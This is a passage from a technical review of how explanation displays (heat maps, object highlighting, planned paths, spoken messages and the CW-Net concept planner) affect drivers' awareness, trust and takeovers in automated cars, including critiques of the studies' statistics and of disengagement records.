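Drivers who saw only boxes rated their situation awareness, on a scale up to 7, 0.61 points higher than drivers with no display and 0.45 points higher than drivers who saw both boxes and paths. Adding the paths seems to have cancelled much of the benefit, and Wang and colleagues suggest that the extra graphics overloaded people.

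Showing the planned path raised trust instead. Trust scores ranged from 0 to 91, and were about 16 points higher with the path and 21 points higher with both displays than with neither. Drivers gave these ratings after events in which the car had been about to hit something. The researchers treat the higher trust as a strength of the path display, but a display that makes people trust a failing car more could be harmful, unless they trust it because they now know when to step in.

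The study's main claim is that the displays improved takeovers by improving awareness. Wang and colleagues tested this with a mediation analysis, which splits a display's effect into an indirect part that works through awareness and a direct part that remains when awareness is held constant. If a display changes awareness by a, and each unit of awareness changes takeover success by b, the indirect effect is a × b. For boxes, a was 0.840 and b was 0.512, so the indirect effect was about 0.43. These numbers are on the statistical model's own scale and aren't percentages. The last column below is the sum of the two parts.

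| Display, compared with none | Effect on awareness | Indirect effect on takeover success | Direct effect on takeover success | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 0.840 | 0.431 | 0.009 | 0.440 |
| Planned path | 0.638 | 0.327 | −0.342 | −0.015 |
| Both | 0.409 | 0.209 | −0.018 | 0.191 |

All three indirect effects were statistically significant, but none of the direct effects was. Wang and colleagues conclude that the displays increased takeover success mainly through awareness. But for the planned path, the direct and indirect effects cancel out, so the best estimate is that showing it made no difference to whether drivers took over. The direct effects are also very imprecise, with a margin of error for boxes that runs from −0.68 to +0.70.

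A simpler analysis would compare how often drivers took over with and without a display. The study's other analysis of takeover success found no significant effect of the display (p = .2), but it also held awareness constant, so it doesn't make that comparison either. With twelve drivers per display, the experiment had only a 43% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect.

Success may also have raised drivers' ratings of their own awareness, because they gave those ratings after each event, when they already knew whether they had reacted in time. Someone who has just avoided a pedestrian will probably remember having been alert. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that knowing the outcome can influence such ratings. Pausing the simulation before the hazard and asking drivers what they had noticed would avoid the problem.

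Another concern is that the summary of takeover outcomes covers only 218 events, although 48 drivers with six failures each should have produced 288. Drivers took over in 186 of the 218 events and failed to in 32, a success rate of 85%. The true rate would be 89% if the other 70 events were all successes, and 65% if they were all failures. Some of the regressions have more than 230 degrees of freedom, which isn't possible with 218 events, so the analyses evidently didn't all use the same events.

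Lighting and visibility had clearer effects than the displays. Drivers took over about 1.1 seconds later when the hazard was hidden at first, and 0.6 seconds later at night. They were less likely to take over at all in these conditions. The published results show slightly lower awareness at night, which contradicts the discussion's description of a "night-time vigilance effect" with higher awareness.

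The drivers were also unusually well prepared, since all had practised with one silent failure before facing six more in a single drive. A driver whose car has made no mistakes for months would have less reason to check for missing boxes.

### Clutter and overtrust

Overtrust means relying on a system more than its abilities justify. A display can increase it by making the car look competent, or reduce it by showing the car's mistakes.

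Colley, Rädler and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Scene Detection, Scene Prediction, and Maneuver Planning Visualizations on Trust*, used imperfect displays to study this. They showed 216 people in the United States a video of a drive through a busy German city and asked them to imagine riding in an automated car. The video could include three layers of graphics, alone or in any combination:

- Coloured shapes over pedestrians, cyclists, vehicles and signs. A neural network computed these from the video, including its errors.
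- Predictions of what others would do. A second network estimated whether each pedestrian meant to cross, and the researchers drew the expected paths of other vehicles by hand.
- The car's own planned path, also drawn by hand.

A network computed the coloured shapes, but they only highlight objects. A person drove the car in the video, so there was no automated decision to explain.

The predictions caused the most problems. Participants who saw them rated their mental workload at 12.4 out of 20, compared with 9.9 for those who didn't. They were more likely to say there was too much on the screen (4.2 against 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 7). They also rated the car lower at recognising pedestrians (4.5 against 5.7) and slightly lower at steering, though everyone saw the same drive.

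Colley and colleagues interpret the higher ratings among people who saw less as a sign of overtrust. They think people who knew nothing about the car's inner workings assumed they were good, and the flickering, imperfect graphics corrected that belief. This is plausible, but the study didn't measure how reliable the car would be, so it can't show which group's trust was more justified. The lower rating for steering suggests that participants may instead have disliked the graphics and marked down everything about the car.

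Showing the planned path lowered trust from 3.5 to 3.1 on a five-point scale, but raised it in Wang and colleagues' simulator. The two studies used different graphics, and participants in the first watched a video as passengers, while those in the simulator were drivers with their hands near a steering wheel. A carmaker can't assume that a planned path, or any other overlay, will affect trust the same way in a different display.

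Overall situation awareness didn't differ between the groups, but participants who saw the coloured shapes scored higher on the part of the questionnaire about understanding the situation, especially if they also saw the planned path. Colley and colleagues favour offering all three layers and letting users switch them on or off. Drivers could then choose the combination of boxes and paths that reduced awareness in the simulator.

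A display can also draw attention away from the road. Gerber, Schroeter and colleagues (2024) studied this in *An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head-Up Display Designs*, with 215 people in a realistic driving simulator who watched entertaining videos while remaining ready to take over. (The heat maps in the title show where the drivers looked and are unrelated to a driving network.) One group saw a bar next to the video that showed how uncertain the car was about the current situation. For a second group, the video paused whenever the car was uncertain. A third group had both, and a fourth had only the video.

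After the video paused, drivers began to switch between it and the road, and they monitored the road even better if they also had the bar. Without these interruptions, the bar had negative effects. Drivers may have treated a glance at the bar as a substitute for looking at the road, though other explanations are possible. A heat map in the corner of an entertainment screen could have the same drawback, and pausing the film might improve safety more than adding any picture beside it.

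### Directing the eyes, and to what

Highlighting appears to influence what people notice. In Alqaraawi and colleagues' experiment, participants with maps listed different features than those without them, and drivers with boxes reported better awareness in the simulator. A bright mark on a worker behind the cones would probably save some searching for a driver who has just looked up from a phone.

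The danger is that the driver's attention stays there. *Saliency-Based Attention Shifting* (Shleibik, Sinclair and Haring, 2025) discusses target fixation, in which a person under stress locks on to one object and stops scanning the scene. A fixated driver may steer towards the object or overlook another hazard. At the roadworks, a driver who stares at the highlighted worker could swerve into the lorry in the next lane.

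They propose a system that would lead the driver's eyes through the scene in several steps:

1. The car detects an object that it can't identify and issues a takeover request.
2. A camera inside the car estimates where the driver is looking.
3. Software computes a saliency map of the areas that matter in relation to the hazard, and selects the brightest ones as stopping points.
4. A head-up display shows a series of cues that guide the driver's gaze from its current position, through the stopping points, to the hazard. Sounds reinforce the more urgent cues.

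Shleibik and colleagues have not yet built a prototype of their proposed design, and they leave tests with drivers to future work. The map in their design estimates what a driver ought to look at, rather than explaining a driving decision. The software computes it from the position of the hazard and the driver's gaze.

The guided route could reduce fixation because it includes more than one place, but it also takes time. If the driver spends half a second on each of two stopping points before the hazard, the first look at the hazard is delayed by a second. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on what the driver would otherwise have missed, and only an experiment could settle that. The system would also need to know where the hazard is, so the route couldn't help in a silent failure.

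This exposes a conflict between explaining a network and guiding a driver's eyes. Suppose the car is steering towards the cones because it is following the old white line. A faithful map of the steering angle highlights the line, which is what an engineer needs to see. But a driver with two seconds left needs to look at the cones, and the better the map explains the mistake, the more it draws the driver's eyes to the line instead. An unfaithful map that happened to highlight the cones would be a better warning. Object highlighting avoids this conflict if the detector finds the cones, because it can mark them whatever the steering network is doing, but it can't direct the driver's eyes to cones the detector misses.

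### Explanations in words, and the time to use them

A sentence can name the problem and the required action, unlike a map, which only marks places. Wiehr, Hirsch and colleagues (2021) compared several ways of handing over control before a construction zone in *Why Do I Have to Take Over Control?*. In a simulator, 23 drivers aged 21 to 29 played a number puzzle on a tablet until they had to take over. Each drive included another danger, such as a driver who kept changing lanes or a lorry with an unsecured load. A beep always sounded 15 seconds before the critical point. Depending on the condition, the drivers heard only the beep, or also heard a general warning 15 seconds before the beep, a spoken explanation just after it, or an early warning that included the explanation.

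The drivers, a small and young group, preferred early notice and spoken explanations to the beep alone, but this doesn't show that they took over more safely. No condition included a heat map, but the spoken explanations included information that a heat map can't express, such as that the red car ahead had changed lanes three times in ten seconds and that its driver might be ill or drunk.

Wiehr and colleagues based the 15 seconds partly on earlier research into how drivers return to the task, in which drivers looked at the road after 3 to 4 seconds. After 7 to 8 seconds they had their hands on the wheel and their feet on the pedals, and had pressed a button to confirm. They first glanced at the mirror and instruments after 12 to 15 seconds. By contrast, a review of 25 studies of urgent takeovers found that drivers had 6.4 seconds on average and reacted after about 3. A driver who followed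 the slower sequence would have run out of time before checking the mirror for the lorry. Reading a heat map would probably take up some of those same seconds, judging by the studies in Müller's review.

Longer explanations also have drawbacks. Avetisyan, Ayoub and Zhou (2022), in *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving*, showed 340 people online videos of an automated car in uncertain situations. The explanations followed Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. The shortest described what was in the scene, a longer one also explained what it meant for the car, and the longest added what could happen next. Some participants read the explanation, others read and heard it at the same time, and a control group got none.

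Trust and mental workload were both highest when the explanation covered what was there and what it meant. Avetisyan and colleagues attribute the higher workload to people actively thinking about the message. Participants were happier with text alone for the two shorter explanations and with text and speech for the longest. They watched videos and didn't have to take control, so the study doesn't show whether the extra mental effort would delay a takeover.

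A heat map corresponds at best to the shortest of these explanations. Avetisyan and colleagues also describe a 2015 driving study by Koo and others in which people drove worse when told only what the car was doing, such as braking. Telling them the reason for it, such as an obstacle ahead, improved their understanding and performance.

The explanation can come after the takeover. In a 2018 experiment by Körber and others, which Avetisyan and colleagues summarise, drivers took control first and then learned why the car had handed over. This improved their understanding of the system and didn't reduce their trust. Researchers could test a computed map at the same point, when the driver has stopped safely and can look at a screen.

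## Evidence from real cars and disengagement records

Researchers have also tested explanations in real cars, with passengers in traffic and with a safety driver on a test track. Neither group saw a heat map of the system that was driving, but the results are relevant to whether one would help. Test teams record why their cars disengage, and an engineer could use those records to check the cause that a heat map suggests.

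### Passengers in real traffic

*What and When to Explain?* (Kim, Yeo and colleagues, 2023) compared three displays in real vehicles, each using mixed reality to add graphics to the passenger's view. The perception display showed what the vehicle had detected, the attention display showed what it was attending to, and the third combined the two. The displays appeared either constantly or only when the traffic was risky.

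Showing what the vehicle had detected made passengers feel safer, improved their trust and situation awareness, and led them to rate the system as more usable. It did so without adding to their mental effort or giving any reason for the car's behaviour. In *Human-centric Intelligibility for Automated Vehicles*, Kim and Kim (2025) conclude more bluntly from this line of research that passengers need to understand what the vehicle is doing rather than why. Perception displays built trust and situation awareness better than "abstract attention heatmaps".

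This is evidence from real traffic for object highlighting and against heat maps, at least for passengers. But Kim and Kim describe their on-road platform as a Wizard-of-Oz setup, in which a hidden person drives while the passenger thinks the car is driving itself. A network can compute a heat map from the camera images, but the hidden driver decides when to brake. If the driver slowed for the lorry at the roadworks while the map highlighted the cones, the passenger would get a poor explanation even if the map showed exactly what influenced the network. A perception display doesn't have this problem, because a box around a lorry is correct whoever is driving. This may be part of the reason the attention maps did worse.

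The hidden driver probably matters less for how passengers behave. *TimelyTale* (Kim, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment by Pai and others that compared real automation with a hidden driver and found no statistically significant difference in what participants perceived or did. That supports using a hidden driver to study passengers, but a map computed from a network still doesn't explain how the human drove.

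In the 2023 experiment, Kim and colleagues also found that an estimate of traffic risk could control when an explanation appears, which was particularly useful when passengers were overwhelmed with information. *Explainability in Automated Driving* (Rakotonirainy, Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) cites this work as evidence that drivers prefer explanations only in critical conditions. That goes further than the original finding, which came from passengers and applied mainly when the display showed too much information.

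A display controlled by traffic risk could also stay blank when the person in the driver's seat needs to know what is happening. For example, if a car brakes for no visible reason on an empty road, the estimated risk may be low. If the detector silently misses a hazard, the risk estimate would have to come from another source.

### Why passengers are not operators

*TimelyTale* deals with highly automated cars whose passengers can read or watch films and aren't expected to take control. An explanation can succeed for them by making the ride more comfortable. At roadworks, a box around the cones shows a passenger that the car has noticed them, which may be all the passenger wants to know. A driver who has to take over needs to know whether the car will steer around the cones and, if it won't, what to do instead.

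The measures differ too. Kim and colleagues (2023) measured how passengers felt about the ride and how well they followed the situation, while an operator's display has to improve braking, steering or a remote assistant's instructions. Wang and colleagues' experiment is closer to an operator's task because its simulator drivers had to act when they faced silent failures.

Higher trust is also a doubtful benefit for an operator. In *TimelyTale*, Kim and colleagues argue that explanations should match trust to what the vehicle can do, not simply increase it. That is hard to test when a hidden human is driving, because the competence the car appears to have is actually the driver's. To test whether a display lowers trust when it should, researchers would have to stage mistakes, which is risky with a passenger in real traffic.

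*TimelyTale* is a dataset of when passengers wanted an explanation and what they wanted to know. Data on the car's motion and on the passenger's body were the most useful for predicting these moments, so passengers may ask for an explanation largely because they have felt the car do something. An explanation just after a sudden stop may be soon enough for a passenger, but a driver who has to prevent the mistake needs it earlier.

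Rakotonirainy and colleagues want the display to depend on what the driver has already seen. If the car slows for a pedestrian the driver is watching, an explanation is redundant, but it may be critical for safety if the driver hasn't noticed the pedestrian. They also distinguish between wanting an explanation because the car behaved unexpectedly and wanting one because the scene contains something odd, such as a mattress on a motorway. A heat map can highlight the odd object, but it may not help explain unexpected behavior, since the driver may have seen every object on the road and still misunderstand what the car is doing.

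### A planner that acts through named concepts

Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the robotaxi company Motional tried to correct such wrong ideas with words instead of heat maps. They describe their method, the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, which they released as a preprint in 2024 and published in *Nature* in September 2026.

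CW-Net works inside the planner. In a typical neural planner, the early layers turn the input into internal features h, and the last part turns these features into a decision y:

y = f(h)

CW-Net inserts a classifier g in the middle. It converts the features into a value for each of several named concepts, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist". The last part of the planner then has to work from those values:

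c = g(h), y = f(c)

Suppose the planner uses only these two concepts and calculates a braking score of 0.8 × c₁ + 0.7 × c₂, where c₁ stands for the stopped vehicle and c₂ for the cyclist. The car brakes if the score exceeds 0.5. With c₁ = 0.9 and c₂ = 0.1, the score is 0.72 + 0.07 = 0.79, so the car brakes. If an engineer sets c₁ to 0, the score falls to 0.07 and the car drives on. So the stopped-vehicle concept caused the braking, whether or not a stopped vehicle was there.

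Changing the two values that CW-Net displays would affect the car, which is not true of most explanations that researchers compute afterwards. A classifier running alongside the planner could display the same values, but changing them would have no effect on the car. A concept also has a name, unlike a bright patch on a heat map.

According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the researchers trained CW-Net on 130 million driving scenes, each labelled with several concepts. They also trained it to imitate the existing planner's decisions. Tomov (2026), one of the Motional researchers, reports in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* that CW-Net's driving performance differs from that of leading planners by less than 1%.

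CW-Net's concepts are part of the driving decision only in a car that CW-Net controls. If a carmaker kept the original planner in control and ran CW-Net alongside it, the concepts would explain CW-Net's decisions rather than the planner's. CW-Net closely imitates the planner, but the two might differ in the unusual scenes that lead to disengagements.

### A phantom stop beside a cone

The researchers put CW-Net on a Motional test vehicle and drove it on a private track with an experienced safety driver. They used an earlier, experimental planner with known gaps, which gave them failures to explain.

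In one case, the car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone. The safety driver assumed that the cone was the reason, but the car still stopped after the researchers removed the cone. According to Tomov, the concept display then showed that the planner was "hallucinating" a stopped vehicle ahead, which he attributes to its past training data.

Removing the cone was a deletion test carried out on the road, so it left no grey rectangle or visible seam for a network to react to. It tested the driver's belief directly and refuted it without CW-Net. The display added another explanation, the stopped vehicle, which the driver could hardly have guessed from an empty road.

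A camera heat map couldn't have replaced the concept display for this stop, because the planner in the preprint doesn't take pixels as input. MIT News describes planners of this kind as processing data from cameras and lidar, but this one receives a list of objects that other software has already detected. A gradient of the braking decision can be traced back only to the entries in that list, unless the engineers can also differentiate through the detection software.

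An engineer could still compute a camera map from the detector, but its value would depend on what was in the list:

- If the list contained a vehicle that wasn't there, a map of that detection's confidence could show what the detector had mistaken for a vehicle, perhaps a shadow or a reflection. This would have been a real clue.
- If the list contained no such vehicle, the detector had made no false detection to explain. Tomov's account suggests this case, since he places the error in the planner. A map of the cone's detection score would have highlighted the cone, correctly, and strengthened the driver's mistaken belief.

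Plain object highlighting would have worked better in the second case. Seeing no box on the road ahead, an engineer could have concluded that the detector hadn't reported a vehicle and checked the planner next. But the driver might just as easily have taken the box around the cone as confirmation.

A gradient computed within the planner would be more useful than either. It could score each entry in the list, along with inputs such as the car's own speed if the planner receives them. A score near zero for the cone would have suggested that it was irrelevant, although a saturated planner can also produce a zero for an object that matters. A display could show the resulting ranking of objects as coloured boxes, but not as a map of influential pixels.

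In an end-to-end car, by contrast, a saliency map computed for the braking command could have addressed the driver's question. If the map had highlighted the cone, the researchers would have learned that the cone wasn't necessary for the stop when they removed it and the car stopped again. A network that had learned to stop at that place might have relied on a lane marking or a building beside the track, and a faithful map could have highlighted it. The driver would still have had to work out why a building should make the car brake.

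The concept "approaching stopped vehicle" also shows only what the planner acted on, not which of its inputs produced that value on an empty road. To fix the fault, an engineer has to trace that value back through the features to the object list, the map of the track or the training data.

### The cyclist and the parked cars

In another case, the car consistently stopped as it approached a cyclist. The safety driver assumed it was responding to the cyclist, but the concept display suggested it was not. According to MIT News, the planner had chosen a path that would have led to a collision, and the car stopped only because its emergency braking intervened when it got too close.

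The two published accounts describe the fault differently. MIT News writes that the model wasn't properly configured to detect the cyclist. Tomov writes that the vehicle did detect the cyclist, but the experimental planner wasn't basing its decisions on that detection. The accounts are consistent if the detector found the cyclist and the backup system used that information but the planner did not.

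If so, object highlighting would have dangerously reassured the driver. A box would have surrounded the cyclist, and a class activation map of the detector's "cyclist" score would have been bright in the right place. Both would have been accurate about the detector while supporting the driver's belief that the planner was handling the situation. The useful evidence was a missing concept. The driver noticed it and became more cautious around the cyclist, and the researchers' later analysis confirmed that the caution was justified.

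The case also shows a limit of CW-Net. Tomov writes that if the car brakes, a concept triggered it, but this holds only for braking that the planner chooses. Here the backup system braked, so no concept in the planner could have identified the cause. Operators also need to know which part of the system acted, as they do when a separate safety module issues a takeover request. A short message that emergency braking had intervened would have given the driver much of the information they got from the missing concept.

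The remaining track case, which involved parked cars, is weaker evidence for the method. In the preprint, Kenny and colleagues used a parallel variant of CW-Net for this case, which is less faithful than the version that makes the planner act through its concepts. A driver can still learn from such a display, but it lacks the guarantee that distinguishes CW-Net from other methods, which is that the planner acts through the concepts shown.

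The researchers checked a fourth case and rightly dropped it because the concept turned out not to have caused the car's behaviour. Even in a system designed for faithful explanations, a concept can appear at the moment of a puzzling stop without having caused it. A safety driver on the road would not have the benefit of that check.

The three cases show an operator changing a mistaken belief about why a real automated car stopped, and they show it more directly than any other experiment with people in a driving role. But three selected cases can't establish how often the display helps. No second safety driver faced the same stops without the display, and a driver who repeatedly sees a car stop in the same place will learn to expect it anyway.

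### When the concepts are often wrong

The names of the concepts are only useful if the values behind them are accurate. In the preprint, they often weren't. Kenny and colleagues measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of a classifier's reports that are correct (precision, P) with the share of real occurrences that it finds (recall, R):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The average over the concepts was 0.31. A concept with a precision and a recall of 0.31 would have this score. It would be wrong 69 of every 100 times it appeared on the display and would miss 69 of every 100 real occurrences. The BIKE concept scored 0.00, which means the classifier identified no bicycle scenes correctly in that test. MIT News, which describes the work as published in 2026, writes that the large training set lets CW-Net identify concepts accurately in a wide range of settings, but the preprint's figures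 don't support that description.

An explanation can score low and still be faithful. If the planner brakes because the stopped-vehicle value is high, the explanation is true of the planner even when the road is empty. The phantom stop was such an error, and it was informative because the driver could see that the concept was wrong. The same display could lead a driver in fog, or a remote assistant with a poor video feed, to believe in a vehicle that didn't exist.

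The BIKE score makes the cyclist case harder to interpret. If a concept almost never appears correctly, its absence is little evidence that the planner overlooked a particular cyclist, because it would probably have been absent for any other cyclist too. The driver's extra caution was still sensible, but the lesson would be that this planner can't be relied on around cyclists in general.

The planner drives almost as well as its competitors, even though it acts only through concepts that are so often wrong. One possible explanation is that F1 depends on a cut-off. A value of 0.4 for "close to cyclist" might count as a miss and still make the planner slow down a little. Rare concepts also tend to have low F1 scores, because a few false reports are enough to outnumber the correct ones. A more worrying explanation is that the values contain information unrelated to their names. A number between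 0 and 1 can encode more than a yes or no, and training that rewards good driving may add other information to it. The planner would then still act through the concepts, as intended, but "approaching stopped vehicle" might partly stand for a sharp bend.

Engineers could test this by rounding each value to 0 or 1 before the planner uses it. If the driving hardly changed, the names would probably be a fair description. If it became much worse, the planner had relied on something that the display didn't show the driver.

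### Predicting what the car will do

An online study, with 120 participants according to the preprint, tested whether the explanations helped people without professional experience of automated cars. Average scores in the two conditions were 3.37 and 5.46, a difference in favour of the explanations. MIT News reports that the online studies used real driving situations recorded on Las Vegas roads, and that the explanations significantly improved people's ability to predict the vehicle's behaviour.

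It makes sense to measure how well drivers predict a car's behaviour, because a driver who foresees that the car won't brake can brake first. Heat maps improved prediction only slightly in Alqaraawi and colleagues' experiment, but participants there were predicting how photographs would be labelled, so the result isn't directly comparable with the one about a car's behaviour. A fair comparison would show the same drives to two groups, one given concepts and the other a faithful map of the planner's inputs.

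The online participants also had no car to control, so the study couldn't test whether a driver can read "approaching stopped vehicle", compare it with the road and act on the difference within three seconds. Like saliency maps, a concept display may be better suited to training than to a live takeover.

### What test teams record

Test teams have been collecting explanations of disengagements for years, mostly from people. *Developing IncidentUIdroid* (Mehta, Chkhaidze and Wang, 2020) describes a system that NVIDIA supplied with its kit for developing automated cars. After every disengagement, a touch screen in the centre of the test vehicle shows a survey about the reason. The co-pilot, who sits beside the driver, can also press a button to report an unpredictable manoeuvre that didn't end in a disengagement.

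The survey also covers comfort, separately for forward-and-back and sideways movement. NVIDIA used the answers to improve the perception, mapping and planning software. In a seven-week student project, Mehta and colleagues rebuilt the application for a tablet and added a way to complete unfinished event surveys after the drive.

Such an entry records what a person believed, which may be wrong even when reported honestly. At the phantom stop, for example, an honest safety driver would have entered "cone". The co-pilot also may not be the one who grabbed the wheel, and a survey completed after the drive depends on memory.

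The Autonomous Driving Lab at the University of Tartu in Estonia has people review images and video after each drive and enter the causes of disengagements in spreadsheets. Hein (2025), in *Automating the Classification of Disengagements Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, tried to automate this work using drives from October and November 2023. The lab sorts disengagements into nine categories, grouped as planned or unplanned. The last column gives an assessment, based on the lab's definitions, of where a camera heat map could help. This assessment is not a result from the thesis.

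| Category | Reason for the disengagement | Could a camera heat map show the cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle (unplanned) | Something blocks the car | Possibly, if a camera network detected it |
| Safety (unplanned) | The driver judges the situation unsafe, for example because the car is unstable | Only what influenced the car, not the driver's judgement |
| Bad engage (unplanned) | The driver restarts the system, but the earlier problem remains | Depends on the earlier problem |
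| Localization (unplanned) | The car misjudges its position or lacks satellite signals | No, if the satellite signal failed |
| Pedestrian crossing (planned) | Someone wants to cross | No, the driver follows a procedure |
| Give way (planned) | The car approaches a give-way junction | No, the driver follows a procedure |
| Turnback (planned) | The car has to turn round and can't reverse by itself | No |
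| Speed (planned) | The road's limit is above the 50 km/h allowed for the automated car | No |
| Stop (planned) | The car has to leave a bus stop or turn round there | No |

All five planned categories follow from rules or from things the car wasn't built to do. A heat map of the last frame before a planned takeover at a crossing might highlight the pedestrian and look convincing, but the driver would have taken over even if the network had handled the pedestrian perfectly. The categories don't show how common each kind of disengagement is, so a map might still be relevant to a large share of events.

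Hein trained eight convolutional networks, each to detect one class of event, and planned to leave uncertain events unlabelled. An earlier thesis by Pirjo Jõelo used fixed rules, which could assign detailed categories only to planned disengagements and still required manual inspection.

Hein also used SHAP, an explanation method that divides a network's output among its inputs. But it explains why a classifier put an event in a category such as "localization", not why the car behaved as it did. The classifier is separate from the driving software and processes an event only after it has happened. It is also trained on labels that people assigned, so if reviewers had consistently blamed the cone for phantom stops, a very accurate classifier would also attribute those stops to the cone.

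### Checking a heat map against the records

Counting how often heat maps of recorded disengagements highlight the object that reviewers blamed would mostly measure the maps' plausibility. If reviewers blamed the nearest object in 70 of 100 cases, a program that always highlights the nearest object would agree with them 70% of the time without using the driving network. At the phantom stop, a map that highlighted the cone would have counted as a success because it matched the person's mistake.

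Some disengagement records are more useful for testing these maps because the cause was not in the camera image. When a car loses its satellite signal or reaches a road with a higher speed limit, engineers can establish the cause from the logs. Suppose the maps for 20 such events highlighted a vehicle or pedestrian strongly in 15 of them. An operator who took the maps as explanations of the handover would have been misled 15 times. The maps could still accurately show what influenced the steering or an object detection, so this test evaluates their use as explanations of handovers, not the quality of the mapping method.

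"Bad engage" events, in which the same problem interrupts the car twice within a short time, offer another check. If the cause is visible and the car has hardly moved, a map for the right target score should highlight much the same thing both times. If the highlight moves from the cones to the lorry while the problem stays the same, the map is suspect. Consistency is only weak evidence in a map's favour, though, because a map of the most noticeable edges would be just as steady.

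To find out whether the highlighted object caused the disengagement, engineers have to remove it and see what changes. They can rarely repeat a disengagement on the road, as Kenny and colleagues did with the cone, but they can replay a recording. The Tartu lab's software already logs messages from the car's components, including the pedals. A replay would also need the camera frames, the object list, the exact software version and the signal that ended automated driving.

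If the planner reads an object list, the engineer can delete one entry and run the planner again. This avoids the artificial patches that make masking tests hard to interpret, although a list without the lorry may still be unusual if the cars behind it remain stationary. With an end-to-end network, the engineer has to edit the images, which brings back the problems with artificial patches. In both cases, the replay is most reliable for the first decision, because after that the car would have taken a different path and the recorded traffic can't react to it.

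Driver-initiated takeovers are harder to use. If a safety driver brakes because the car seems to be heading for the cones, the record ends before anyone knows whether the car would have hit them. A replay can show the planner's path at that moment and whether removing an object changes it. But the driver's judgement caused the disengagement, and the best record of that judgement may be the driver's own answer, given before seeing any map.
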